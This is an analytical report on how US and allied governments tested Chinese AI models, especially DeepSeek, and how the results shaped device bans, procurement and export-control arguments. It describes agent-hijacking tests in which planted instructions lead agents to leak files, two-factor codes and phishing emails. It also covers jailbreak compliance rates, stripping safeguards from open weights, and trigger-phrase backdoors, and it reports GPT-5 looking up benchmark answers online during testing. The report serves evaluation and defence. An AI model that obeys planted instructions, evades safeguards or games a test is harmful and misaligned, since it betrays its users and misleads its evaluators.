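# Government Evaluations of Chinese AI Models and Their Use in Procurement Bans and Export-Control Arguments

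## Who tests foreign AI models and which decisions the results can reach

Since early 2025, governments have tested and investigated AI models made by Chinese companies. Officials and legislators have cited the findings when removing Chinese apps from government phones, writing government procurement rules, and debating which American chips China should be able to get.

Most of this began with DeepSeek, a company that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model together with a free phone app. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem in writing before answering, and it came close to the best American systems of the time. Within a week the app topped the American iPhone download chart. On 27 January the share price of Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers use, fell by more than a sixth.

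Governments had two reasons for alarm. The first was information security, because large numbers of people, presumably including some civil servants, were typing questions and documents into a service with servers in China. The second was strategic. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI processors to China since October 2022 to hold Chinese developers back, yet DeepSeek seemed to have nearly caught up, and at low cost. It had put the cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at $5.6 million, a figure that American security agencies have since called misleading. The two concerns call for different evidence and different remedies, but both were discussed under the name "DeepSeek".

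### The app, the interface and the weights

The name DeepSeek also covers three products. The first and best known is the app and its website. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek collects chat history, device details and typing patterns, and stores them in China, where the law can compel companies to share data with the state. The second is the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends text to DeepSeek's servers and receives answers. People using that software may never see DeepSeek's name. The app and API make up the hosted service, in which DeepSeek runs the model and receives whatever users send. DeepSeek can also filter the model's answers, erasing those on forbidden subjects before users read them.

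The third product is the set of weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone may download, use and modify, and so run outside the developer's app or API. An agency sends no data to DeepSeek if it runs R1 on its own machines or rents it from an American cloud company, though in the second case the cloud company handles the data. Avoiding DeepSeek's hosted service therefore removes most of the data-transfer problem.

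*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that US government testers still found censorship when they ran DeepSeek's weights locally, which suggests that the censorship was trained into the model rather than applied by a filter on the service. Such censorship can be easy to miss. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluator working only in English would have found little censorship.

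Two security weaknesses also come with a model's weights. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. Agent hijacking means planting instructions in an email or document so that a model acting on a user's behalf obeys the attacker. The severity of both depends on the model, so security findings are poorly suited to generalizing about "Chinese models". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Beijing developer, formerly called Zhipu, reports that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it succeeded.

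Open weights bring a further risk that banning government use of a model does not address. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. The report also cites press accounts of break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

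Modification also blurs what counts as Chinese. Developers can make a derivative model from an existing one by further training, compression, merging or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it trained small models from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from R1 and published the results. The Llama-based models combine American weights with Chinese training, so a law against "Chinese models" has to say whether it covers them. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that companies can rename a derivative and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

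In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other developers abused distillation, which the agencies accept as a legitimate and useful technique in itself. The developers allegedly used proxies to extract billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. Testing the finished weights can at best give hints of this. The American companies' account records are better evidence, but outside testers do not normally see them.

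### The bodies that produce findings

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and duties. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and international competition. It would look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' models. It would also defend American technology against foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome. None of these duties lets CAISI impose bans, recalls or fines, and its agreements with developers are voluntary.

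In its AI Action Plan, released in the summer of 2025, the White House told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The first came out that September and rated DeepSeek's models behind American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI tests models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It gives the same tasks to the model under study and to reference models for comparison. It writes some benchmarks itself and takes others from outside. Carnegie Mellon University researchers built the one it uses for software exploits, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a 600-question chemistry test from Scale AI. Scale keeps those questions private because models learn widely circulated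 tests and then score better than they should. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the government had to be the one to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

Evaluators also use reference models to measure the capability gap between the best American and the best Chinese models. They can state it as a difference in score or as a delay. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which is a delay of roughly six months. On hacking tasks, its nearest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which is a delay of about four months.

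To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, ran them on its own cloud servers, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check the setup. It did not query Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API, and it warns in its report that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Its results therefore apply to the weights and are not evidence about where the app sends users' data, which was the concern behind the first bans. CAISI tests American models through the companies' cloud services instead, and for capability tests it uses non-public versions with some safeguards switched off. It could hardly do this without the companies' cooperation.

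In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on leading models. The centre still published on two Chinese models in July, so either the order did not cover foreign models or it took time to take effect. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing and had no permanent director, and former officials said that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed news of a plan to move three senior officials there. By then the centre had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The evaluations published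 from September 2025 to July 2026 carry the older name.

Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has a budget about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. Like CAISI, it tests models and publishes results but cannot forbid a release. The two institutes issued their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before the date it had set for publishing the weights. Because of how the model was available for hosting at the time, they could run only a selection of tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

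Other bodies have enforcement powers but rarely run benchmarks. European data-protection regulators work from a company's privacy policy and its answers to their questions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, they can order a company to stop processing people's data, as Italy's authority did with DeepSeek ten days after R1 appeared. This power applies to the hosted service, since a model run on a local machine sends no user data to the developer. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to combining testing with enforcement. The EU's AI Act lets it demand documents from developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

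Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies draw on secret intelligence, incident investigations and what companies tell them. They publish their conclusions, but often not the evidence behind them. For its 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-tool maker Anysphere, three American companies examined over their use of Chinese models. They also held closed roundtables, received classified briefings and put part of their findings in a classified annex. A legislative committee can subpoena testimony, but it has to persuade an agency or get a bill through Congress to have a model banned.

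### The decisions and their legal tests

American testing bodies therefore depend on others to act on their findings. Five kinds of decision are relevant, and their legal prerequisites differ greatly.

| Decision | Who makes it in the United States | Evidence the law requires | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban: no use of an app or service on government phones and computers | Agency heads, state governors, the cybersecurity agency CISA for civilian federal agencies, or Congress | For a CISA directive, a known or reasonably suspected security risk; for an act of Congress, none | Mainly the app and website |
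| Procurement bar: no purchase or use by agencies or their contractors | Congress, or the homeland security, defence or intelligence chiefs by exclusion order | For an order, a supply-chain risk and a chance for the company to reply; for an act of Congress, none | Whatever the text names, including weights inside a product |
| Security advisory | NSA, CISA, FBI | None | Nobody is bound to follow it |
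| Entity List listing: exports to a named foreign organisation need a licence | A committee of several departments, with Commerce in the chair | Specific facts about the organisation's conduct or the risk it poses | Goods and technology going to that organisation |
| Chip export licence | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, with other departments | The chip's technical performance, the buyer, the destination and the use | Processors |

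None of the measures in the table requires anyone to test a model. An agency head who wants DeepSeek off staff phones can cite its privacy policy and the location of its servers, without any test scores for hijacking or mathematics. Congress can even name a company in a statute without publishing any finding. An exclusion order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 requires more. A council of agencies must first recommend the order, and the company gets notice and thirty days to argue against it. A good evaluation of the weights could matter there, because the question is whether a particular product endangers government systems.

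Advisories are not binding, but agencies usually write them to prompt action. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence on them, and subtly degrade the answers they give to users suspected of distilling their models. Private buyers can also read it as a warning about the Chinese models themselves, whatever the agencies' immediate purpose.

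The Entity List has the most explicit test of the five, and it concerns an organisation's conduct and connections. The Export Administration Regulations require reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Commerce listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, eighteen months before CAISI tested GLM-5.2, so that evaluation played no part in the decision. The listing also did not stop Americans from getting the model, because it restricts what they may send to the company, and downloading the weights does not send the company anything the rule covers.

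Model test results have the least direct bearing on chip export controls. Whether a processor needs a licence for China depends on its technical capabilities. Officials then weigh the buyer and the intended use under a policy that can range from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. A benchmark score for DeepSeek has no formal role in either step, but it can matter earlier, when the government decides where to set the technical limits and how strict the policy should be. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over those decisions by exempting them from the usual public notice and comment requirements and from ordinary court review of agency action. The bureau that writes the chip rules and the centre that tests the models both report to the Secretary of Commerce.

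## What the US evaluation of DeepSeek measured and found

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive US government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. Press coverage mostly repeated a few headline ratios, which are hard to interpret without knowing which models CAISI compared on which tests.

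### The models and the tests

According to NIST, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: the original R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1, the most capable of the three. It compared them with four American models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 were frontier models, among the most capable available. GPT-5 mini was a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, and gpt-oss was an OpenAI model with open weights. The evaluation did not cover V3.2-Exp, a newer model that DeepSeek released in the week the report came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025).

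CAISI evaluated DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six covered security and political content. Ticong reported that CAISI tested the model's weights rather than the hosted service, as it had with GLM-5.2.

CAISI used public benchmarks and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford objected that nobody outside the government could reproduce the results from the private benchmarks. Hartford makes "uncensored" open models and considers the whole evaluation a political attack on open research. Keeping benchmarks private keeps their questions out of models' training data, and outsiders can still check much of the evaluation because it used well-known public tests of coding, science and mathematics. The hijacking tests used AgentDojo, a public framework, with additions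 that CAISI has published. Hartford's objection is stronger for tests that CAISI wrote and scored itself, such as the political questions.

### Performance

NIST wrote in its summary that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, by the widest margins in software engineering and hacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, lists scores for most of the same models on eight benchmarks, and these results are more mixed.

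| Benchmark (per cent solved) | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
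| GPQA | Advanced science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The best American score is higher than V3.1's in every row, but the gap on MMLU-Pro is only 1.2 points, which few users would notice. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics contests and, narrowly, on GPQA. It scored higher than gpt-oss, the only American model here with open weights, on six of the eight benchmarks and lower on the two hacking ones. Tom's Hardware's statement that OpenAI and Anthropic outperformed DeepSeek in all tests is therefore true only if DeepSeek is compared with the best American model on each test.

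NIST also reported that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and hacking. This percentage is relative to the number of tasks DeepSeek's model solved. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7 per cent of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points, or 22 per cent more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved more than 80 per cent more tasks.

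GPT-5's Cybench score may be slightly inflated. CAISI reviewed transcripts of models attempting the benchmark and found three instances of GPT-5 looking up an answer online, but none of R1 or R1-0528 doing so. It is unclear whether these came from the runs behind the published score. Even if they did, and GPT-5 tried each of the 40 puzzles only once, they would account for 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

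Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI also found developers' own scores tended to be higher than outside testers' scores, particularly in software engineering. A model's score depends on which tools it can use, how many tokens it may use, and chance. An agency comparing products should prefer scores that a single tester obtained under the same conditions, so CAISI's figures are more useful for that purpose than the developers'.

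### Cost

CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with GPT-5 mini because the two performed similarly, and found that GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average to complete the performance benchmarks. This surprised many readers, since DeepSeek was known for being cheap. Developers advertise a price per token, but CAISI measured the total cost of completing the benchmarks. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes at great length or needs several attempts.

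News reports misstated this figure. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35 per cent more. But if a job costs 65 cents with GPT-5 mini and a dollar with V3.1, V3.1 costs about 54 per cent more. Tom's Hardware applied the saving to American models in general. NIST encouraged that reading with a heading that refers to "comparable U.S. models" in the plural, although the figure compares only GPT-5 mini and V3.1.

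Hartford complained that CAISI had alleged a higher cost per token without giving a method. That complaint misreads the finding, which concerned the cost of whole tasks, and Daily Security Review notes that CAISI explained how it chose the pair and acknowledged the limits of the comparison in its report. A more serious problem for a government buyer is that the comparison uses list prices. An agency that runs the weights itself pays for processors, electricity and staff, whether or not anyone is using the model. Its cost per task depends heavily on how busy it keeps the machines, so self-hosting could be much cheaper or much more expensive than CAISI's figure implies.

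Ticong also reported that DeepSeek's models took 1.7 seconds to respond on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for the leading American models. Speed depends partly on the hardware, so another host might get a different result. The cost finding no longer held by May 2026, when CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American reference model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Adoption

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the starting point was presumably low.

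Comparisons with gpt-oss are more informative, but they conflict. NIST's figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads as R1 in the first month after release. Kimi K2 Thinking, at the same age, had a tenth as many as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' queries to many models, DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks, about 25 per cent more than gpt-oss in its first month, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review adds that, by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models on public sites outnumber those of models from the major American providers combined.

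Hartford thought it misleading to count downloads while warning about national security, since a downloaded model sends nothing to China. He is right that the download figures don't measure data exposure. But they indicate how widely any weakness in the weights could spread, which is the more natural way to read them alongside CAISI's security results.

### Agent hijacking

In a hijacking test, the evaluator sets up a simulated workplace with emails, files and tools, and gives an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising messages. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction, and the agent fails if it follows that instruction. CAISI had added attacks to AgentDojo, including instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger and to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

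Even agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

NIST's announcement does not give the rates behind the factor of 12, so it could mean 12 per cent against 1 or 60 per cent against 5. For one type of attack, Ticong reported that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor codes, the one-time numbers people enter along with a password, in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for American models.

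This means that the DeepSeek agent tried to leak the codes about nine times as often. The difference is 33 percentage points, or 330 more attempted leaks for every 1,000 malicious instructions that reach the agent. A buyer can use the ratio to rank the models but not to estimate harm, because failure rates of 0.9 and 0.1 per cent would give almost the same ratio with a difference of less than one point. To estimate harm, the buyer would multiply the difference by the number of attacks the agent is likely to face, which might be close to zero if it reads only internal documents and large if it opens mail from the public.

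Some results cannot be expressed as a ratio because the American model's rate was zero. Daily Security Review reported that, in one set of tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none.

Attackers who keep trying can also get past the American models, despite their low failure rates. If an agent falls for 4 per cent of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At a failure rate of 37 per cent, five emails would give a 90 per cent chance. An agency therefore has to restrict what its agent can do whichever model it buys, but with DeepSeek's the restrictions would have to stop many more attacks.

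Other kinds of attack can produce a different ranking. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested newer models against attacks on the resources that an agent uses, keeping the agent software and tools the same. The attacks succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 84.1 per cent against DeepSeek V4 Pro. This result does not contradict CAISI's, because both the models and the attacks were different, but it suggests that a buyer should not treat "12 times" as a lasting difference between Chinese and American models.

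### Compliance with malicious requests

In the jailbreak tests, CAISI combined openly malicious requests about harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 per cent.

The ratio is again about 12, but this test measured jailbreaking, in which the user tries to misuse the model, rather than hijacking, in which the user is the victim. Jailbreaks are a much smaller risk for an agency that gives a model only to its own staff than for a company that runs a public chatbot.

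Results also vary by model version. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek V3.2 in 9.6 per cent of attempts and on a related model, V3.2-Speciale, in 45.3 per cent. The choice of attack can matter even more. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, got past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the subject. The cloud company Ubicloud gave the same model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks in a July 2026 comparison. A high score on one set of attacks is weak evidence of safety, because a real attacker can choose another. CAISI's 94 per cent is stronger evidence of vulnerability, because a widely known technique was enough.

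Such scores mean less for open-weight models because, as CAISI noted in July 2026, whoever hosts a model can get around its safeguards. This applies equally to OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's R1.

### The comparison with other open models

Hartford's main technical argument was that CAISI had attributed to DeepSeek a feature of open models in general. Open models generally have fewer layers of protection than commercial ones, he wrote, and CAISI should have tested others, such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon. This concern is reasonable because companies that sell access to a model can place filters around it, so a hosted American model may look safer than an open model run without filters largely because of the filters.

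But CAISI did test an American open-weight model, gpt-oss. It was at least as robust against hijacking as every DeepSeek model. Under the jailbreak, it refused most of the malicious requests, while the DeepSeek models complied with most of them. Hartford mentions gpt-oss only to call its larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak", and he gives no test results of his own.

The results for gpt-oss considerably weaken his argument about jailbreaks but are less decisive on hijacking. CAISI calculated the factor of 12 against GPT-5 and Opus 4 alone, and "matched or exceeded" suggests a smaller gap between gpt-oss and the best DeepSeek model. An agency that has decided to run an open model on its own servers cannot use GPT-5, so the factor of 12 probably overstates what it would gain by choosing gpt-oss. It would also give up some performance, since V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on most of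 the benchmarks in the table. GPT-5 mini won the cost comparison, but it may not resist hijacking as well as the larger models used to calculate the factor of 12.

One American open model is also a small sample. Ubicloud's comparison adds a second, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 99.4 out of 100 for resisting planted instructions. The Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scored 99.8, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 59. The hijacking test used only ten AgentDojo scenarios, so small differences mean little, but a 40-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither open weights nor Chinese origin seems to make a model easy to hijack. The weakness appears to be specific to DeepSeek, and a developer could presumably fix it with further training.

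Hartford also wanted CAISI to test early American models such as GPT-3, to show that they had once been just as vulnerable. The comparison might help explain DeepSeek's weakness, which he attributes to a smaller budget for safety training, but it would not help anyone choosing a model in September 2025.

### Political content

CAISI asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and checked their answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's position. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong gives 5 per cent for V3.1 in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI used a larger set of questions when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, and on that set R1-0528's answers in Chinese matched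 about 26 per cent of the party's talking points. NIST warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

Hartford found it unsurprising that a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese censorship law reflected Chinese views, and he did not consider this a security flaw. He also complained that CAISI had not looked for American bias in American models. He was right that it had not. The American models answered the same questions, but the scoring counted only the Chinese government's claims, so it could not have detected a slant towards Washington.

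The slant is difficult to remove, whether or not it counts as a security flaw. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes tests in which developers building on Chinese models struggled to get rid of it. Researchers at the China Media Project, writing in Lingua Sinica, found that even versions of DeepSeek advertised as uncensored still repeated official claims, for example about Taiwan. This would matter to an agency that used the model to brief officials on China or answer questions from the public, but very little to one that used it to check spreadsheets.

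### Running the weights on government servers

An agency that hosted the model itself would keep its data away from DeepSeek. Another benefit, according to the UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is that the developer cannot later change or withdraw a model that someone is already running. Hartford accused NIST of deliberately blurring the difference between the app and the weights. He invited sceptics to run the model with a network monitor open and see that it sends no data.

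His experiment works for a model that only answers questions, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can send email or open web pages. An attacker who hijacks the agent by planting an instruction can make it send them the agency's data, and the attacker need not have any connection with China. This risk comes from the model's weights together with the permissions the agency grants, so moving the model to a government server does not remove it.

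Added safeguards can reduce the risk from agent hijacking. The agency could block the agent from sending email or have a staff member approve each message. It could also run a second model to screen inputs and outputs, as Hartford recommends for any open model. A hijacked agent that can only read documents and write summaries might still produce a misleading summary, but it could not send two-factor codes to a stranger.

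CAISI's figures do not measure how well an agency's own safeguards would work. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), which tests a framework for building agents, argues that overall attack rates are not enough to judge this and recommends testing the whole system an organisation will use, including its tools, file readers and permissions. On this view, CAISI's results give an agency good reason to test a DeepSeek agent carefully before using it, and perhaps to prefer a model that needs less protection, but they do not show that a DeepSeek agent cannot be used safely.

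The evaluation also left open whether Chinese open models contain backdoors. In a letter to Lutnick dated 1 August 2025, which the Office of Senator Todd Young (2025) published, senators had asked the Commerce Department to identify any backdoors in these models, as well as any threat from data flowing back to China. None of the findings NIST announced eight weeks later concerned backdoors, and Hartford is right that CAISI presented no evidence of any. But his network monitor cannot rule them out. In principle, a developer could train a model to misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code, only when it encounters a particular phrase. This would produce no suspicious traffic, and ordinary benchmarks would probably miss it too.

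### The Commerce Secretary's statement

In NIST's announcement, Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The first remark fairly describes the hacking results and, to a lesser extent, the software engineering results, but not the general-knowledge scores or the comparison between DeepSeek and gpt-oss. CAISI was more cautious than the Commerce Secretary. In disclaimers from the report quoted by MeriTalk, CAISI says its measurements are "known to have methodological limitations" and that it does not claim a model's "superiority over any other model" by including it.

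The second remark goes well beyond the evidence. CAISI had tested three models from one company, whereas "foreign AI" includes every other Chinese developer and those of allied countries. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, later proved a counterexample because it resisted hijacking. CAISI also did not study reliance, which would have meant examining what happens to an organisation when a foreign supplier cuts off or changes a service. A supplier cannot do either to weights that the organisation already holds. In a post on X quoted by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick also warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI", but none of the 19 benchmarks measured Chinese control over a model that Americans run themselves.

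Axios reported that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, hoped CAISI's report would win more support from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The bill targeted DeepSeek's app on government phones and computers, but CAISI had not tested the app.

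## Why governments banned DeepSeek from official devices

Most governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices did so months before CAISI published its evaluation. The US Navy was among the first. On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, the Navy told its personnel not to use the company's models "in any capacity". *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) surveys the measures that followed in North America, Europe and Asia, and is the source for most of the table below. The Australian and Czech entries come mainly from those governments' documents, and the Commerce Department entry comes from a Reuters report about a message to staff.

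| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What the measure covered | Stated reason | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | DeepSeek's models, for work or personal use | Security and ethical concerns | The model's origin |
| 30 January | Italy's data-protection authority (a privacy order, not a device ban) | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | Breaches of EU privacy law | The privacy policy and the company's answers |
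| Around 1 February | Taiwan's digital ministry (advice) | The service, in government departments | Information security | None known |
| Around 1 February | Governor of Texas | The app, on state devices | Links to China | None known |
| 4 February | Australia's Home Affairs secretary | Products, apps and web services, on federal systems | Data collection and exposure to foreign government orders | An unpublished intelligence assessment |
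| Early February | South Korean ministries, including defence and foreign affairs | Access to the service from ministry systems | Information security | None known |
| 7 February | Canada's chief information officer (a recommendation) | The chatbot, on government mobile devices | Collection and retention of personal data | None known |
| 11 February | Governor of Virginia | The app, on state devices and networks | Data security | Outside research on the app's code |
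| March | Bureaus of the US Commerce Department | DeepSeek, on government devices | Protecting the department's systems | None known |
| 9 July | Czech government, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency | App, website and API, but not models run locally | Chinese law, data collection and weak security | Analysis of the app, classified information and other countries' bans |

### How strong the early evidence was

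The published evidence for the first bans was thin. The Navy referred to the model's "origin and usage" but cited no finding about either. On 30 January, the House of Representatives told its staff that they could not use DeepSeek and warned that attackers were already using it to spread malicious software. That risk had little to do with how DeepSeek handled data.

Virginia's order was more specific, citing security research that found code in the app capable of sending login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States. It also noted that the app switched off encryption on some Apple devices.

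Oregon blocked DeepSeek the next day, partly because the company collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which could identify people by how they type. The Florida Department of Financial Services' *Chief Financial Officer Directive 2025-01* (2025) also lists keystroke patterns among the data DeepSeek captures. Both states seem to have taken this from DeepSeek's privacy policy. But DeepSeek later told South Korean investigators that it had never collected such data and had written that passage before deciding what the app would collect. The company had obvious reasons to say this while under investigation, but a privacy policy is still weaker evidence of what an app collects than of what the company allows itself to collect.

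Some American states plainly treated Chinese ownership as sufficient reason to ban an app. Arkansas banned DeepSeek together with the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8, and Nebraska's order covered applications owned by affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party.

An employer doesn't need much evidence to remove an app from its own phones. DeepSeek's privacy policy was enough to show that official documents could end up in China, and a ban caused little disruption because staff could use other chatbots. Staff also can't take back a document once they have pasted it into a chatbot, and Pentagon staff had used DeepSeek's for about two days before the Defense Department's network agency blocked it on 28 January.

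Governments had much less evidence that Chinese officials had obtained data through DeepSeek. In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that DeepSeek passed American users' data to the party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). A connection to a state-owned carrier would make it easier for officials to get the data, but it does not prove that they did.

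Some concerns applied to any outside chatbot. On 29 January, India's Finance Ministry told its staff to avoid all AI tools on office computers, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Britain issued no general ban. Its National Cyber Security Centre called using DeepSeek a "personal choice" for the public, but warned that anything people typed would be sent to China and be subject to Chinese law. The Department for Work and Pensions let its staff use some language models on work devices, but not DeepSeek.

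### What the bans left available

Australia's ban leaves room for some uses of DeepSeek's models, although it sounds comprehensive. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that Home Affairs secretary Stephanie Foster objected to DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and to the exposure of that data to a foreign government's orders. According to The Japan Times (2025), a threat assessment by the intelligence agencies had found the risk unacceptable. Both of Foster's objections concern data that leaves the government's control.

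Following the federal direction, the South Australian Government told its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services, but exempted open-source language models that an agency runs on a government system with suitable precautions. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* has the same exemption. It also lets investigators and regulators use the app itself when their work requires it, provided they install it on a separate device with no access to official information, log in with a generic email address, and enter only public information.

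The exemption's wording fits ordinary software better than AI models. It requires that "the entire codebase is available for inspection". DeepSeek publishes its weights and the code for running them, but an inspector can't tell how the model will behave by reading billions of numbers. A strict official might conclude that R1 doesn't qualify, although the drafters presumably meant to exempt models like it.

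Several officials and researchers made the same distinction. Jonathan Kummerfeld, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Sydney (2025), thought the Australian ban was prudent because users could not control what happened to data they gave the chatbot, but said Australians could build their own systems on DeepSeek's discoveries without that risk. India's technology minister suggested hosting the model on Indian servers after security checks. While South Korea's privacy regulator was investigating DeepSeek's app, its chair called the use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", provided that agencies watched for security problems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*.

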